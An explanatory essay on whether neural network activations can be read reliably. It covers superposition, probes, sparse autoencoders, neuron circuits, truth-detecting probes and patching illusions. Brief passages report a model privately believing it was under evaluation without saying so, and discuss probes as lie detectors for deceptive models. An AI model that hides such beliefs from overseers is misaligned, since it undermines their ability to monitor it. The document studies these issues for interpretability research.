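# Whether neural network representations can be read reliably, and whether models can report on their own

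## What it means for an activation to represent something

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear step. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Interpretability researchers study what these lists represent. For example, a language model processing a film review computes thousands of numbers at every word, and a researcher may want to know whether some pattern in them represents the film, the reviewer's opinion of it, or the fact that the text looks like a test. The researcher may also want to know whether the model can report what the pattern represents.

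Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every later layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back onto them. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) analysed transformers in terms of this running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. If x is the stream at one position, a block of the network updates it in two steps:

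x′ = x + (output of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the network's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

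### Features as directions

An activation of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Much of the field works on the assumption that a network stores a property of its input, a feature, as a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the activation is a sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

in which W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. To read a feature off, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The result is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

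That definition combines two separate ideas, as Chris Olah, who helped write it, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that features add together and grow or shrink by scaling. The other is that each feature takes up a single dimension. Olah thinks the first is more fundamental. It can be true without the second, since the days of the week might lie along a curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and still add to other features.

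An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each number separately, which makes the individual axes special, so it is at least sensible to ask what a single neuron represents. The residual stream has no special axes. If we applied any invertible linear map to its coordinates and undid the map in the weights that read the stream, the model's outputs would not change. Researchers must therefore find directions that represent something in the stream by some means other than examining individual coordinates.

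### Superposition

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, at the price of some overlap. Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature vectors is −0.5. The network stores the features as the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. It reads each feature back by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

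| Features present (1, 2, 3) | Readings | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the rectifier removes all the interference and the reading is exact. With two active at full strength, the reading shows the right pair but at half their strength. If the second feature has less than half the strength of the first, the rectifier sets its reading to zero. With all three active at full strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

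So the scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 13.5 percent of inputs and two or more on about 0.7 percent. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and rebuild them, and found the same dependence on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions, trained on dense features, kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. The five directions formed a pentagon when the features were equally important and each was active 5 percent of the time. Without the rectifier, superposition never helped. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

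Superposition was an appealing idea because it offered an explanation for why single neurons were so hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like these is called polysemantic. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one explanation of it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

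In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* directly challenged the explanation, arguing that the field misread its original evidence. The paper estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

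This argument is about neurons, so the arithmetic of the triangle still applies to the residual stream. A large model has far more neurons than its stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons write distinct meanings, the stream has to hold more meanings than it has dimensions, and the neurons' vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

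Three tools recur in the evidence on both sides. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. The usual form is logistic regression, which finds a direction w such that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a))

is near 1 for activations a that have the property and near 0 for those that lack it. An even simpler recipe for a direction is to average the activations on positive examples and subtract the average on negative ones.

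Steering changes an activation instead of reading it. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength α, replaces the activation a with a + αv while the model runs, and observes the effect on the output.

Probing and steering of this sort both start from a property the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone and learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry,

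f(a) = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + c)

and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is a unit vector, the direction of feature i. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many entries at once. Newer designs often replace the penalty with a hard limit. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), the autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features from 8 billion activations of a 512-neuron layer.

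This loss does not depend on how the network later uses a direction. In the triangle, when features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is w₁ + w₂, which equals −w₃. A dictionary of the three true directions can rebuild it with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth entry along −w₃ reduces the penalty to λ with equally good reconstruction, even though no such feature exists. Experiments are needed to tell whether real dictionaries pick out the features that real networks use.

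### Four claims

When researchers write that a state "represents" a property, they may mean any of four things, each stronger than the last:

1. The property is decodable from the state.
2. The network uses the state because it carries that property.
3. The state has the property as its content, so that it can misrepresent.
4. The model can report the state.

The first three follow the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding takes from the philosophy of cognitive science in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation", whether or not it meets these criteria.

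The sentiment of a text is a good test case because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied it with most of the tools above. They used short template reviews ("I thought this movie was" followed by an adjective) to look for a direction separating positive adjectives from negative ones. Five methods found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.99. When words from ordinary web text had extreme values along these directions, GPT-4 judged them to have the matching sentiment in 78 to 89 percent of cases.

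A probe that recovers a property from activations shows that the property is decodable, which is a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a network's contextual word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore succeed on the activations whenever it could succeed on the text. Success with a simple linear probe is more informative, but it still needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which probes and sparse autoencoders yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

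A model may also not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. When a model counts the commas in a review, for example, the review's sentiment may be readable from its activations without affecting the count. Testing whether a model uses a property requires intervening on the activations. Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, on real review sentences that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, while erasing random directions changed it by less than 1 percent. In a steering experiment, they added increasing amounts of the negative direction while a model continued a very positive review, and the continuations became steadily more negative. The erasure is better evidence that a model uses the direction. Steering shows that adding the direction can change the output, but, as Tigges and colleagues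 note, it may produce activations that would never occur normally.

Their results also suggest that a direction can be good for decoding a feature even if the model makes little use of it. Of the five directions, the one found by logistic regression was the best at sorting words in GPT-2 small, with 89 percent accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the activation's value between a positive and a negative review along the direction found by the same method flipped only 17 percent of the model's answers, compared with 54 percent for a direction trained specifically to change the output.

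Even if a network uses a state, it can be unclear what the state represents. In "Don't doubt it", GPT-2 small's early layers give "doubt" a negative reading, which turns positive some layers later. If the state represents the sentiment of the phrase, the early layers were wrong and later ones corrected them, but if it represents only the tone of the word by itself, the early layers were right. An erasure experiment at the early layers would give the same result in either case.

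*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, uses the example of someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night. If a state fires for horses and also for cows in the dark, correlation alone gives it the content "horse, or cow at night", so it never misrepresents anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The standard solution appeals to function. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails, and an activation might likewise be for marking horses if training shaped it to do that. Content then depends partly on how the network was trained, which correlations in the finished network can't reveal. As the dialogue notes, this solution is awkward for language models. Training shaped them to predict text, so a model that predicts a false sentence well has made no error by that standard.

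Harding instead counts a state as incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. Researchers can at least test this by changing the state and checking whether behaviour changes to match. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not make the possibility of error a separate condition for content, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

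The fourth claim concerns what the model says about its own state. GPT-2 small has a sentiment direction, but nobody expects this text-completion model to describe it. More capable models can also have a state without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. Even a correct statement about a state may not be a report of it. A chat model asked whether it internally registered a review as positive can answer "yes" just by rereading the review. The answer counts as a report only if it depends on the state, so that it would change if a researcher altered the state but not the text.

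Reading activations has become more important in practice because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic to inspect activations directly. Researchers disagree about whether an activation has a definite content that present methods can recover, or whether the same numbers support many readings and the one reported depends on the method or the researcher. They also disagree about whether a model that describes its own states is drawing on those states or inferring a likely answer from the text in its context and what it learned in training.

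## The case that internal features can be read as content

Some researchers think that activations have definite content and that current methods can recover much of it. They base this view on a hypothesis about how networks combine features, and on experiments in which changing a supposed feature changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect from its label.

### Addition and scaling

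The hypothesis is the linear representation claim. If r(f) is the vector that a feature f contributes to an activation, the claim is that

r(f₁ and f₂ together) = r(f₁) + r(f₂)

r(f at c times the strength) = c · r(f)

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah describes two properties of linear representations, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". On this view, the activation for a hostile review in French includes a vector for hostility plus a vector for French. A more hostile review would have a longer hostility vector pointing in the same direction.

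Neither equation requires a feature to lie along a single line. Olah argues that if some features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability research can carry on with little change. If addition and scaling fail, researchers have to reopen questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights. We can see why from the way a network reads its own activations. A neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with its weights q, after a rescaling step that treats all features alike. If the activation is a sum of features, the dot product splits up:

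q · (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …) = x₁(q · W₁) + x₂(q · W₂) + …

Each q · Wᵢ is the strength of the connection from feature i to that neuron, and it is the same for every input. If the vector for "French" changed with how hostile the review was, that connection would have no single strength, and a researcher could describe what a weight does only one context at a time.

Suppose the days of the week are seven directions evenly spaced around a circle. A probe for Tuesday would still find a direction, which is why Olah counts earlier probing and steering results as support for the linear claim even if features have several dimensions. But the circle is harder to read. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so an activation for Tuesday also gives a reading of 0.62 in the Wednesday direction. Nothing singles out those seven directions as the features, either. Olah accepts that there would be infinitely many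 features if every direction on such a shape counted as one.

### Dictionary features in 2023 and 2024

The best-known evidence for readable directions came from sparse autoencoders. When Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The features their autoencoder found were much easier to explain, including one that responded to DNA sequences.

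In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and found features for famous people, cities, countries and type signatures in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. A feature that tracked only particular words could not respond to both a French sentence about a bridge and a photograph of it. The features also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

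A label such as "brain sciences" implies that the feature fires only when the topic is present (specificity) and whenever it is present (sensitivity). Researchers can check specificity by reading the passages where a feature fires. To measure sensitivity, Anthropic researchers had a newer Claude model rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts, and checked whether the matching features fired. The passages contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The labels for the other three fit only loosely, and the researchers found some evidence that several features together covered one broad topic.

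The dictionary was also far from complete. It had 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare, and that researchers might never be able to resolve the rarest. Later studies questioned whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses at all.

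### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought neurons were unusable. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. A circuit is a small set of units and their connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task.

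Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the difference between the two scores, m, measures how well it does. To test a circuit, the researchers leave its units alone and fix all other units at their average activations. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m for the full model − m with nothing)

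where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit fixed at its averages and everything else running. It should be near 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many to test one at a time, so the researchers estimate each neuron's effect:

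score = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × (change in m per unit of activation)

A neuron that fires at 3 on the plural and 1 on the singular, and adds 0.2 to m per unit, scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The second factor is a gradient, the slope at one point, and after many nonlinear steps it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. That takes ten passes through the network in this set-up, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

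Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which needs only one pass to take the gradient through a simplified version of the model. Wherever the model applies a nonlinear function, RelP replaces it with multiplication by a constant. For example, Llama's neurons use the function z · σ(z), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. RelP holds σ(z) at the value it had on that input. When two varying quantities are multiplied together, RelP gives each half the credit. The simplification affects only the choice of neurons, because the researchers measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

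Researchers chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four subject-verb agreement templates, then tested them on 40 new pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were roughly as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and the attribution method RelP closed the remaining gap with SAE features. However, agreement is a simple task and the comparison used ready-made SAE dictionaries, so better dictionaries might still beat neurons on harder tasks.

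The researchers then tested questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require an intermediate step, Texas, that the question does not mention. Automatic tracing on this example found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions, written automatically by another system, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using learned features. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions.

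The steering results are more convincing. When the researchers rescaled each group's activations, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation because it separates things that normally occur together. Texts that mention Dallas also tend to mention Texas and Austin. A neuron that fires on all of them might be part of the reasoning, or it might be a by-product of the word "Dallas" that nothing later in the network uses. Observing the neuron on more text can't distinguish these cases, but rescaling it while keeping the question the same can, because any change in the answer must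 then come from the neuron. After the intervention, the model named another state's capital, as we would expect if the group passed "Texas" on to a later step. A model that was merely damaged might have produced nonsense. This is close to Harding's test for content, which is whether behaviour changes to match the altered state. However, the researchers chose the multiplying factor separately for each group, and critics argue that interventions can mislead too.

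Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. On the agreement task, they started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

### How many neurons have one main job

A sparse circuit could still consist of neurons that each do many unrelated things in other contexts. Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job addresses that possibility. The reason for counting poles is the way neurons work in most current language models. For an input x, a neuron's activation is

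h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds h · d to the residual stream, where g, u and d are fixed vectors of learned weights and SiLU is the z · σ(z) function above. The SiLU factor acts as a gate. It is large when g · x is large and positive, and close to zero or slightly negative otherwise. The other factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can add d to the stream on some inputs and subtract it on others. Cammarata counts these separately. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative therefore counts as two clean poles.

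The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Besides the 90 percent, they classed about 7 percent of poles as having two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. Cammarata says the result depends on how far the auditors look into weak activations and on what they count as one thing. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but on inspection it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Cammarata treats all these numbers as rough indications.

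Whether a neuron seems polysemantic also depends on which of its uses count as related. Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the combination look less arbitrary and counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts at random. It helps less with interpreting the neuron on a particular input, because "iy" and "do it yourself" still mean different things.

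The essay's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied the field's first examples of polysemantic neurons. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with a modified architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that a neuron in the original that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be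 roughly right, since a researcher can say what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network combines it with thousands of others.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses a more explicit standard. It traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

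AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Substituting these for the real ones recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
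- A model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Scoring 95 percent is not very hard, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The simulation is a much better test. If a description were only roughly right, the activations simulated from it would fall on the wrong tokens, and the model's predictions would get worse.

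These descriptions work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue are the ones that matter. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in their model, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. That may not hold for other models. Theirs is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, and the test left one always-active MLP untouched. With the same limit on the rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has no such experts, had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token, and the largest had to keep 21.5 percent. Accurate descriptions of only the strongest few percent of activations would leave out more of what models like these use.

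Shone and Dunlap, in their work for Anthropic, asked instead what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. Each case covers only one occasion, so the figure could miss neurons that add different concepts on different occasions, and it does not confirm Cammarata's 90 percent.

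To interpret the vector that a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates a vector at an intermediate layer into words by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes at that layer affect the model's later computation. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that noisy positions can corrupt this average, and built an improved version of the lens. Errors in the lens carry over into judgements of whether two contributions are related. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This finding bears directly on the linear claim because, although addition and scaling hold for a neuron's output by construction, nothing in the architecture guarantees that later layers will treat the vector the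 same way.

### Neurons or dictionaries

Defenders of neurons and of dictionaries agree that activations have readable parts but disagree about what those parts are. Arora and colleagues point out that a dictionary only approximates the model and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. They think it wise to explore the neuron basis fully before training anything else. Cammarata goes further and thinks researchers should study the network's own mechanisms directly, because those mechanisms never needed untangling.

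The main argument for dictionaries is the number of features a model has. A hundred times 13 million features is more than a billion, so most of Claude's features presumably could not have a neuron each. Shone and Dunlap suggest how neurons could still represent so much. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off have about a million possible combinations, so a model can store far more facts than it has neurons while each neuron keeps a readable meaning. A defender of dictionaries could reply that the combination is then the feature. The disagreement is partly about what to call a feature, but it still matters in practice whether a researcher has to find the combinations or can work from the neurons.

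The right unit may also differ between parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If that is right, a researcher could interpret an MLP neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions to read the stream.

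Practical tests don't clearly favour one unit either. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors that neurons add can steer a model about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team, which trained the dictionaries of 2023 and 2024, has moved away from trying to break whole models into interpretable components. According to Lindsey, it now prioritises safety work with nearer-term uses, such as learning what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

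## The case that the same activations allow many readings

Sceptics can accept most of the evidence for readable features and still doubt that an activation has one correct reading. They object mainly to the method, because a test that confirms a correct reading is not much use if it also confirms wrong ones, or several incompatible ones.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. "Dog" might get the label for adverbs, and would keep it in every sentence. Because the labels are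 random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP probe did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and a probe can use them to predict labels without using any grammatical information.

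Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that they don't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48 percent on random labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels without any help from the activations.

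Researchers can also design a control for the shortcut that worries them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into a run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes, across two models, scored higher than this control.

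Passing such a control still shows only that the activations contain the information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes or acts on.

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction, accuracy fell. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, or normally inactive components may take over, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out.

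### Probes for truth

A probe that could identify which statements a model represents as true might work as a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on simple true and false statements, with impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model. Their probes, trained on other subjects, were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes were 37 to 41 percent accurate, worse than guessing.

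A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18 percent on the negated statements, because it would misjudge the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The real probes did better, but they weren't tracking truth. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53 to 60 percent.

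Training on more negated statements would probably help. The deeper problem is that researchers can train a probe only on statements they are sure are true or false. Among these, the true statements are also the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online, so a probe for any of these properties would get the same score. On the disputed questions for which people most want a lie detector, a statement can be true without being commonly believed or easy to verify.

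Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues, avoids labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a loss of exactly zero, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this result at the model's last layer, where the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, and accuracy was 55 percent. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to prevent this and had reported over 80 percent accuracy on many datasets, but the rescaling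 did not prevent it on these sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to ask what a state would need in order to count as a belief. They set four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on statements the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** the readings for a statement and its negation fit together, and rewording a statement doesn't change its reading.
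- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state as it would on a belief when it produces its output.

Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses this representation. Such use is generally hard to test because behaviour also depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but the two will say different things.

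None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think the question is open, and argue that a model trained only to predict text might track truth because doing so improves its predictions. Their results are evidence against particular probes on a model that is now old. A possible lack of uniformity is a more general problem for probes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. If that is typical, a model may track truth in several ways and have no single state for a probe to find.

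### Interventions that take a new route

Interventions were supposed to fix the weakness of probes, but they can mislead too. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, records an activation a, and copies it into a run on another input, where the activation is b. To patch along only one direction v, a vector of length 1, the researcher replaces b with

b + ((a − b) · v) v

Researchers often use an optimiser to search for any direction v that changes the output as desired. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one such method.

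Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

The output is always x, and the third unit carries it. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Here is what happens when we patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

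| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched along the third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along an equal mix of the first two | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes half of it into the second unit, and this changes the output. This direction looks just as good as the third unit if we check only the output, although the network never uses it to pass on the input.

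They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names, in that MLP and in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

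| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the output, yet removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect. By contrast, removing the part of the residual-stream direction that the relevant attention heads don't read makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

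Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and view these as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across units. They test the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, by removing its disconnected part, and the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8. The output drops only if the shortened vector keeps its new length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, returns the output to 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

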